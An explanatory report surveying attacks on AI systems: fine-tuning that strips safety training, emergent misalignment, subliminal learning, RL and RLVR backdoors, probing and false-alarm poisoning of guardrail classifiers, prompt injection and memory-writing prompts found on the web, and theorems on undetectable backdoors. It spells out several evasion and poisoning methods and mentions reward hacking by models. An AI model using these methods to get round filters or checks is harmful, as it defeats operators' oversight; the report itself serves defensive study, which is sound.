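Fine-tuning a model on ten examples can undo safety training that used many thousands, partly because safety training may change the model very little. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model without safety training opens its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" half the time, and then continues with harmful content 90% of the time, for a total of 45%. If safety training lowers the chance of "Sure" to one in 1,000 and changes nothing else, the total falls to 0.09%. The model looks safe, but if an attack makes it open with "Sure", it still continues with harmful content 90% of the time.

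Qi and colleagues tested two pre-trained models that had received no safety training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. When the researchers forced the answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates dropped to 2.1% and 1.0%. They also compared how these models and their safety-trained versions predicted each token in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones. When the researchers forced safety-trained models to begin with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

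Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then stop halfway. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it wrote itself. Once nearly all its answers to harmful requests open with a refusal, it rarely gets a low score for a harmful answer that opens differently.

This also explains why the tuning attack works so quickly. In the example above, the loss on "Sure" is −ln 0.001, or 6.9, while the loss on the rest of the harmful answer is −ln 0.9, or 0.1. Gradient descent makes its largest corrections where the loss is high, so training on harmful examples quickly makes the model likely to begin with "Sure" again. When Qi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps of gradient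 descent, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens.

Developers can train models to suppress unsafe answers beyond the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains in stages, and measures how strongly the training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. The average suppression across three models was 9.0 between the 20th and 100th tokens, compared with 3.3 for standard preference training. The models also better resisted attacks that force the opening of an answer, though these differ from attacks that tune the model further.

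### Emergent misalignment

Tuning on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on deliberately insecure code, gave malicious answers to prompts unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) found it with several other datasets and with reinforcement learning. It also appeared in models that had never had safety training, so the loss of that training can't fully explain it.

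Wang and colleagues compared the models' internal activity before and after tuning, using sparse autoencoders to break that activity into many separate features. One feature, which they associate with a toxic persona, had the most influence on the malicious answers. On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including villains, and tuning on insecure code makes the villains more prominent.

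Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found support for this in four open models. By adjusting single features, they made a normal model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought a misaligned model almost back to normal. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on artificial instruction-response pairs made from the same content did. This is a problem for firms, which usually supply tuning data as instruction-response pairs.

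A reviewer at the shop might check new tuning data for threats and insults and see only some poorly written code. The effects could turn up in replies to customers, and a few spot checks might miss them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is uneven across test questions. If the shop did notice, a little more tuning could repair the model. Wang and colleagues restored normal behaviour by tuning on a few hundred harmless examples.

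### Preferences hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, would leave a reviewer even less evidence. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student sometimes named that animal as its favourite. Clarke and colleagues used a similar design in their experiment with number lists and German.

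Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular way of tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of parameters with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, LoRA adds the product of two narrow tables:

new W = W + (α/r) × B × A

B has 4,000 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,000 columns. The number r is the rank, and α sets the size of the addition. At rank 8, training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

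Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with 10,000 number lists for each animal. Before training, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned wolves. After training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, the share was 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Across the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The 50.4% result came from using the same system prompt in training and testing, and the share fell to 12.9% when the test had no system prompt.

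Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a dependable channel. That is reasonable for an attacker who can't choose the training settings. However, LoRA is popular because it is cheap, and a shop would normally keep the same system prompt in tuning and in use, where the effect was strongest. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its tuning service works, so it is unclear whether this explanation also covers Cloud and colleagues' results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The traits that Nief and colleagues transferred were also trivial, such as a favourite animal, tree or band.

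### How rewards amplify rare outputs

Reinforcement learning usually aims for high rewards while keeping the model close to its starting point. With π for the policy in training, π₀ for the starting model and r(y) for the reward of an output y, the objective is:

maximise over π: (average of r(y) under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The setting β determines how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives an objective of this form for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, with extra terms that limit each step.

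The best policy has a simple form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π*, the objective is β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy can score higher than π*.

Training therefore multiplies the probability of each output by e^(r/β) and rescales. Suppose the shop's assistant has a 0.0001 chance of granting an undeserved refund in reply to a certain request, β is 0.1, and somebody arranges for that reply to earn 1 unit of reward more than any other. Multiplying by e^10, or about 22,026, raises the reply's weight to 2.20, while all the others together keep a weight of 0.9999. After rescaling, the reply's probability is 2.20 ÷ 3.20, or about 0.69.

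If β were 0.2, the multiplier would be only e^5 and the probability would rise to about 1.5%. But a larger β also makes it harder to teach the assistant anything useful. Making the unwanted reply rarer before tuning helps surprisingly little. At the original β, the attacker needs a reward advantage of 0.92 to raise the reply's probability to 50%, and 1.38 if the reply starts out a hundred times rarer.

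The formula describes the result of ideal training, but in practice an answer has to appear during training before it can be rewarded. GRPO generates a group of answers to each prompt, often eight, and an answer with a probability of 0.0001 has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing in a group of that size. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer in eight gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, their adjusted scores are 2.65 and −0.38 respectively. If all eight get the same reward, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. An attacker therefore needs prompts that the model already sometimes answers in the unwanted way.

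### One prompt and a hostile judge

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to remove safety training with a single prompt. They trained each of 15 open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, on one request for a fake news article that could cause panic, and supplied no example answer. The model wrote eight answers at a time, and GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to those that followed the request closely, contained more harmful content and gave more detail.

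OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B initially gave harmful answers to 13% of the requests in Sorry-Bench, a test with 44 categories of harm. After training on a single prompt, it did so for 93%, including requests about violence and other subjects that the prompt didn't mention. Its scores on ordinary tests hardly changed. The effect was smaller on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful requests, where the rate rose from zero to 46%.

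Safety training that covers only an answer's first few tokens could explain part of this, but the single-prompt training also changed how a model judged requests. Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma3-12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, and the average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96 after the training. An operator who used the tuned model to screen incoming requests would therefore have weakened the screen as well.

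The attacker in this experiment has a copy of the model and full control of its training, so a shop customer could not do the same by sending emails. The result mainly concerns open models, whose safety training does little to stop anyone willing to retrain them. Microsoft (2026) adds that safety training still meaningfully reduces harmful output in many real deployments.

### A correct checker that rewards harm

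In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers to problems such as sums, so an attacker has no rater to bribe or reward model to poison. Guo, Shi and colleagues (*Backdoors in RLVR*, 2026) still planted a backdoor without altering the checker. The attacker only needs to contribute exercises to the training set, for example by publishing a dataset that developers download.

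Each poisoned exercise combined a maths problem, a harmful request and long instructions that served as the trigger. If a model refused the harmful request, the instructions led it to stop before solving the maths problem. The checker graded only the maths, so refusals earned no reward, while harmful answers that ended with the right number did. The researchers added 200 of these exercises to 8,000 ordinary ones and trained five models on the combined set. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled when the trigger was present.

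| Model | Before training | After training on clean exercises | After training on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe as those trained on clean exercises, and about as good at maths. The attack worked similarly well when Guo and colleagues varied the amount of clean data but kept the number of poisoned exercises the same. Souly and colleagues had found much the same for simpler backdoors.

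The attack depended on careful selection. Guo and colleagues tried candidate exercises on other models and kept those that produced a mix of successes and failures, as the arithmetic of GRPO would suggest. When they left out the check that an answer was both harmful and mathematically correct, success on one test fell from 72.0% to 25.8%.

They also compared this with planting a backdoor through example answers in a 3-billion-parameter model. About 50 examples matched the effect of 200 exercises on requests like those in training. But on different kinds of tasks, such as writing harmful code, the backdoor from 200 exercises worked 81.9% of the time and the one from 200 examples only 38.9%. Two defences against backdoors reduced the success rate of the example-based attack to below 30%, but left that of the reward-based attack at 57% or more.

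Guo and colleagues concede that the trigger is easier to detect because it consists of lengthy instructions rather than a single code word. A developer who read one of the 200 exercises would also find a harmful request in a maths problem. The risk is greatest for developers who combine large public datasets without looking at them.

### Corrupted rewards and badly chosen ones

Models can also exploit a reward without any attacker, which researchers call reward hacking. In the 2025 study by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, for example, the model learned to write only stock openings for its AI grader. Qi and colleagues describe shallow safety training in similar terms, since a model can earn nearly all the reward for being safe by learning only to open with a refusal.

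Under the formula for π*, a reply that earns one extra unit of reward becomes more likely by the same factor whether a customer faked the ratings or the shop chose a bad measure. The shop can restrict who supplies the rewards if an outsider is corrupting them, but if the measure is wrong, protecting it only ensures that the model keeps learning the wrong thing.

The backdoor in the maths exercises falls between the two, because the attacker corrupted the exercises but also relied on a checker that tested only the final number. A developer could remove the poisoned exercises or penalise harmful content, but the penalty would need another classifier, which the model might learn to fool. Attackers have this problem too. Russinovich and colleagues had to harden their own hostile judge against reward hacking, presumably because a model could otherwise score well without doing what they wanted.

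### Probing a guardrail classifier

The shop can also change how its system behaves without training the assistant, by moving the threshold of its abuse filter, a guardrail classifier. A customer can learn a lot about the filter by sending it messages.

Suppose the filter blocks his 16-sentence email because of a single sentence. He can find that sentence in four messages by sending the first half to see whether it gets through, then half of whichever part contains the problem, and so on. He can then try rewording it. Real classifiers weigh the whole text, so the search would usually take longer, but he would still learn something from each verdict.

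He would need less time if the shop told him the filter's score. He could then keep a change that lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.74 and look for another. If he sees only "blocked" or "accepted" and the threshold is 0.5, both versions are blocked and he can't tell that the second is closer to passing. Hiding scores and limiting attempts therefore slow him down, but he can still practise on a similar filter of his own and rely on what works there also working on the shop's.

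Probing can also reveal when the threshold moves. An attacker can keep a few emails that the filter narrowly blocks and resend them every week. When they start getting through, he knows that the shop has loosened its filter or retrained it.

### False alarms on purpose

Most attackers want a filter to miss something, but some may want it to block too much. A rival could post a review of the shop's kettle that contains threatening phrases. If the shop screens the whole prompt, including retrieved reviews, the filter may then block every conversation about the kettle, and customers may never learn why. In NIST's terms, this is an availability breakdown.

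False alarms can also lead the shop to weaken the filter. Suppose it blocks 400 emails in a normal month, 360 of them abusive and 40 honest complaints, so 10% are false alarms. An attacker sends 360 harmless emails, such as questions about horror films, worded so that they score between 0.6 and 0.7. The filter now blocks 760 emails, of which 400, or 53%, are harmless. The operations team sees that most of the blocked emails are harmless and raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8.

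The numbers then improve because the attacker's 360 emails get through, so most of the false alarms disappear. But abusive emails that score between 0.5 and 0.8 now get through too, which may have been the attacker's aim. If the shop retrains the filter instead, honest contractors will label the horror-film emails harmless, and the filter may learn to treat the words in those emails as harmless. This would be a form of clean-label poisoning.

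To guard against this, the shop could test each new threshold on a fixed set of old emails before adopting it, to see how much abuse the change lets through. It could also check whether the false alarms come from a few new accounts. Neither check is foolproof, because a real change in what customers write about can look much like an attack.

### Classifiers that read written policy

Some guardrail classifiers are language models that read the rules as text, which lets an operator change what they block by editing a paragraph. The GPT-4 judge that Qi and colleagues used in 2023 worked this way. Its prompt contained a policy on prohibited uses, the user's request, the model's answer and instructions for scoring.

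But such a classifier has the same weaknesses as prompts. An attacker can write a message that resembles a rule or a verdict, and experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that putting tags around the message won't reliably prevent this. Anyone who can edit the policy can change what the classifier allows, and the shop may not treat a change to a policy document as a change to its security software.

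An attacker can also exploit the rules as written. Suppose the shop's policy blocks threats against staff, with an exception so that customers can report threats they received. An abusive customer can then present his own threat as something a stranger said. The classifier would follow the policy and still let the threat through. A stricter rule would block his threat, but also some honest reports.

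If the same text also guides the labelling of training data, a bad exception could affect later versions of the filter even after the shop deletes it from the prompt.

### Screening the data and testing the result

A supplier that offers tuning as a service can screen customers' data before training and test the model afterwards. Qi and colleagues examined both methods in 2023. To test the screening, they ran the 100 harmful examples from their attack through several moderation tools.

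| Tool | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 17% | 21% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.7 | 4% | 17% |
| Detoxify, threshold 0.7 | 6% | 27% |

OpenAI's screening of tuning data at the time flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. The GPT-4 judge gave all of them its highest score for harm, which means much better screening was already possible. But neither the judge nor the other tools tested flagged the ten examples of the obedient character. OpenAI learned of the results before publication and may have changed its screening since.

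Better screening would still miss data that look harmless but do harm, such as the Alpaca dataset or lists of numbers. Screening also requires the supplier to read its customers' data, which may be confidential.

Suppliers can mix in safety examples during tuning. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 23.0% of the time after tuning, instead of 91.8%. When they tuned the model on the Alpaca dataset, adding 250 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further. In each case the model remained less safe than before tuning.

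Tests run after tuning can catch the damage from Alpaca because they don't depend on what the data look like. Microsoft recommends running them alongside the usual capability tests. Backdoors are the main difficulty for these tests. Qi and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests that each ended in a three-word trigger, together with 100 plain harmful requests paired with refusals. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with the trigger and 4.2% of plain requests, compared with 1.8% of plain requests before tuning. The increase on plain requests is about eight answers out of 330, which a tester could easily put down to chance.

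Screening the data and testing the model are more useful together than either is alone. A good screen would probably have caught the data for this backdoor, because it consisted of openly harmful requests and answers. Tests could catch the obedient character, but only if the supplier used the system prompt that came with it. Tests for subliminal learning have the same limitation, because the effect largely disappeared when Nief and colleagues used a different system prompt. A supplier should therefore test a tuned model both with the system prompts its customer will use and without one. It can't do this if the customer withholds the real prompt until the tests are over.

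## What do real attackers use?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks on ratings and tuning described so far. Evidence of what other attackers do comes from incident databases, security companies' logs, surveys and scans of the web, and most of it concerns cruder methods.

### Guessing instead of calculating

Many laboratory attacks on classifiers, such as the fast gradient sign method, use gradients to choose how to alter an input. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics, so security teams have not prioritised defences against gradient-based attacks.

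They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was unsure of about 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training set.

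Apruzzese and colleagues looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found tricks known for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reuses 100 of these pages and counts 13 with no visible logo and 12 with a different one. It warns that nobody can confirm an attacker's strategy without asking the attacker, so a missing logo could be deliberate evasion or sloppy work.

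The sample could also have missed more sophisticated attacks. It came from pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have excluded any page that someone had optimised until the detector confidently passed it. On their closing slide, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer that they can't prove it yet.

This evidence is stronger against the claim that attackers use gradients than against the claim that they exploit statistical learning. A model trained for average performance tends to fail on pages unlike any in its training set, and a phisher can stumble on such a page without knowing why it works. Gradients only speed up the search for inputs that fool the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which uses gradients, concedes that a real attacker might instead make random changes and keep the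 best.

Attackers can also use skill instead of calculation. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually judge an attack by the number of queries it needs, which suits the contest but may not suit a criminal who has to act quickly. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, three gave a cost in money and none counted people's time.

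Real systems also give attackers less information. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques, and the early ones are meant to block attempts to test it with large numbers of messages. Its verdict isn't immediate, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't freely inspect or query systems that detect network intruders. It repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade such a system.

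### Microsoft's testers

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, between 2021 and October 2024. It reports that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better.

In one operation, a model that accepted text and pictures usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on a picture. In another, the testers used hand-written prompt injections to find out which internal functions an application had, then to make it write a script that called them. Running the script gave the testers users' private data. Another application processed video with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video library. A specially made file could exploit a known flaw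 in FFmpeg to reach the company's internal systems without involving the model.

These are testers' experiences, so they show what would work rather than what criminals do. Bullwinkel and colleagues also don't report how often each kind of technique succeeded. They explain the preference by saying that most models took little effort to jailbreak, so attackers had no reason to use a more demanding method. Such methods may become worth the effort as models become more resistant.

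### What practitioners say

Surveys of practitioners have been fairly small. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations. Of these, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Poisoning was the attack the organisations most often named as a serious threat to their business.

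Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners in 2022. When Grosse presented the results at a research seminar that July, the practitioners' apparent lack of concern about most academic attacks started a debate. Some participants from industry said that "real attackers guess", and those discussions led to the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues.

A larger survey, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), asked 271 practitioners how they used AI and compared their answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks. Each attack was possible in some real settings, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information outsiders seldom get, such as details of the model or its training data.

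None of these surveys can measure how common attacks are, because a practitioner can only report an attack that she noticed.

### Instructions planted on web pages

Prompt injection doesn't require gradients, and anyone with a website can try it. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems. These were on 9,676 pages, about eight per million addresses, and came from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample.

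They found another 3,312 instructions through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The table covers all 15,387 instructions, some of which appear in more than one row.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
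| Revealing whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, person or website | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Website operators themselves wrote about 80% of the instructions found in Common Crawl. Many apparently wanted to keep AI companies from collecting their pages, so it is debatable whether they are attackers.

The instructions seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when given a page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved.

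About 99% of the instructions found in this scan told the model to abandon its task, but the researchers had searched for phrases that do so. The figures therefore describe crude injections better than careful ones. The email in the EchoLeak demonstration read like a request to a colleague, and a search like this would probably miss similar text on a web page.

In April 2026, Google reported a similar scan of several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. Its Gemini model sorted the matches before people reviewed them. Most were pranks, promotion, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to deter AI agents. One sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published.

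Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The archive also leaves out most social media, and neither scan covered private email, which would give attackers a more direct route to an assistant like the imaginary shop's.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached a more alarming conclusion in March 2026. It wrote that attackers were "actively" weaponising indirect injection, based on data from its own security products. Attackers aimed to produce irrelevant output in 28.6% of cases and to destroy data in 14.2%. But Unit 42 didn't say how many cases it counted, and it graded severity by the attacker's apparent intent, so a hidden line asking an AI system to delete its database counts as critical even if the instruction could not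 work.

The 12 examples Unit 42 published range from a blog that asks AI readers to print "cabbage" five million times to pages that try to make an agent send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Unit 42 also describes a more elaborate case, separate from those 12, that it first reported in December 2025. A scam advertisement for military glasses contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it, using different ways of hiding the text. This looks like a real criminal attack, since the seller stood to make money from it, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad checker.

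### Firms that write to an assistant's memory

Companies also plant instructions to promote themselves. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that it had reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts meant to make AI assistants remember a company favourably. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including one security vendor, in more than a dozen industries.

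The usual method was a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company in later conversations. Free tools generate such links, and their makers advertise them as a way to get more recommendations from AI systems.

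Training a model to rank instructions by their source may not help much here, because the prompt arrives as the user's own message. The assistant would have to detect that the user clicked a button that sent a prompt she hadn't written or read.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not say how many assistants had stored the instruction or changed their recommendations. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some behaviours reported earlier. Still, 31 ordinary companies use the technique in public, so it is well past the experimental stage, even if it often fails.

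### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. Few people read them, so some researchers suspect that the sites are aimed at the software that collects text for AI systems. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers, and seven of the ten linked to articles on the network.

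In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed that this was evidence of successful manipulation. In their test of four chatbots, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. They argued that chatbots cite these sites mainly on subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered.

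The two tests used different questions and chatbots, so both sets of figures could be right. Neither test shows that propaganda changed a model's parameters. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article may have found it through a web search, and in that case removing the site from the search results would solve the problem.

A shortage of reliable sources doesn't rule out manipulation either, since a propagandist can choose subjects that nobody else has written about. Similarly, the backdoors in the pre-training experiments worked because no clean document contained the trigger phrase. It is plausible that somebody is trying to influence chatbots this way, but there is little evidence of a lasting effect on trained models.

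### Ordinary flaws in AI software

An attacker who can take over the computer a model runs on may not need to mislead the model. PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building neural networks, traditionally saved models in a format that can contain code as well as numbers, so opening a stranger's model could run the stranger's code. PyTorch offered a restricted loading mode to prevent this, but in April 2025 its developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a malicious file run code even in that mode. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

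MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contains several real incidents of this conventional kind, alongside exercises by researchers. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to Python's public package index under the name of a component that PyTorch's test versions used. For several days, people who installed a test version on Linux could get the malicious package, which collected files such as login keys from their computers.

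Another case involved Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines. Ray ran jobs for anyone who could reach its control page, and some firms had left that page open to the internet. From September 2023, attackers used those firms' machines to mine cryptocurrency and stole passwords and access tokens stored on them. An attacker with such credentials might be able to replace a model or edit its training data directly.

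ATLAS also describes a fraud against a Chinese tax system that checked faces. Two people bought photographs of other people's faces and turned them into videos. They altered phones to send these videos to the face check in place of the live camera picture, then issued false invoices worth about $77 million. The fraud relied on the altered phones as much as on the recogniser's inability to tell a video from a live person, and it did not need an optimised adversarial image.

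Code bugs and model errors can be hard to tell apart from the outside. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Suciu and colleagues (2017) searched machine-learning programs for bugs by feeding them large numbers of altered inputs. They reported five vulnerabilities and showed that a malicious input could corrupt a program's output through a bug, even if the learning algorithm was sound. If the shop's abuse filter passed an obvious threat, its engineers might blame the training data when the fault was in the code that reads attachments, and retraining the filter would not fix it.

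### Why the record is biased

Many poisoning attacks probably go unreported, because a well-made backdoor leaves ordinary test scores unchanged. A firm that finds one has little reason to announce it, because there may be no stolen customer data to disclose and the news would make its product look unreliable.

Security vendors have a reason to publicize the attacks they sell protection against. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published the same week as Google's scan, describes planted instructions for fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys. Even if the examples are real, they don't show how common such instructions are, because a vendor can choose the worst ones from a very large amount of traffic.

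Incident databases can add errors. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the memory prompts to more than 50 companies, but Microsoft had found about 50 prompts from 31 companies. Counts can also mix attacks on AI systems with other incidents involving AI. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, it is an attack on an AI system only if somebody manipulated the agent or the target was also an AI system.

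### Common, rare and unproven routes

Allowing for those biases, the evidence is strongest that attackers use simple changes to wording or appearance that get past a filter, hand-written jailbreaks, and ordinary flaws such as exposed servers and malicious packages. Instructions planted in web pages are also well documented, although they appear on a tiny share of the web and most seem to be pranks, promotion or attempts to keep AI systems away. Attempts to write to an assistant's memory are common enough that marketing tools exist for the purpose.

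Confirmed harm from the more specialised methods is rarer. Outsiders do try to poison systems that learn from users, as spammers did with false reports to Gmail. People also tamper with the prompts and software around a model, as in the unauthorised edits to Grok's prompt and the malicious code in Amazon Q, though the Amazon attack failed. EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and the web scans found few serious attempts to steal data.

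So far, almost all known examples of gradient-based evasion, backdoors planted through pre-training text or preference comparisons, and poisoned reinforcement-learning exercises come from research. The lack of real cases probably means that attackers rarely use gradient-based evasion, since they have easier ways to get past a filter. It is weaker evidence that nobody has planted a backdoor, because an attacker may leave one unused for years.

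## Can these weaknesses be fixed?

Fixing a weakness can mean removing it, bounding it or making it tolerable. Parameterised queries, for example, remove SQL injection from a program. Bounding a weakness means guaranteeing a limit on it, such as that nobody can change a filter's classification of a certain email by altering fewer than 45 training examples. A weakness is tolerable if attackers can still mislead the model but can't do much harm by it, perhaps because the imaginary shop's assistant can't send money.

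Several theorems suggest that some of these weaknesses can't be removed, but each depends on strong assumptions.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied training that makes bad behaviour rare without eliminating it. They describe a language model P as a mixture of two components:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

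P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone types a prompt. Safety training lowers α. But a prompt changes the weights, because text that P₋ would be far more likely to write than P₊ shifts weight towards P₋. Let β be the least evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that an average sentence from P₋ gives in its favour. The theorem is that a prompt of this many sentences is enough to bring out the bad behaviour:

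(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Here ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to that of the bad component, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the Llama family of models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If ln(1/α) is 20, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 4.7, so five sentences would be enough even though α is only about two in a billion. Making the bad component another thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences.

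Researchers tested this prediction on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so they tuned a copy to behave badly and used its sentences to prompt the chat model. The chat model's behaviour deteriorated after a few sentences, roughly as predicted.

The theorem applies only if text in the prompt counts as evidence about how the model will behave. A model that kept a user's words strictly apart from its own might hardly shift its weights, though Ye and colleagues found that current models separate roles poorly. The attacker also needs a long enough prompt, so Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting its length could help in theory. Finally, the theorem covers only what the model writes, so the shop's refund code need not act on it.

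### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm could build in a backdoor based on digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier would check whether minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, form a valid signature for the rest, and approve the loan if they do. The firm could then sell applicants the right digits.

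Without the key, finding even one input on which this classifier differs from an honestly trained one would take an unrealistic amount of computing power, so the bank's tests would all look normal.

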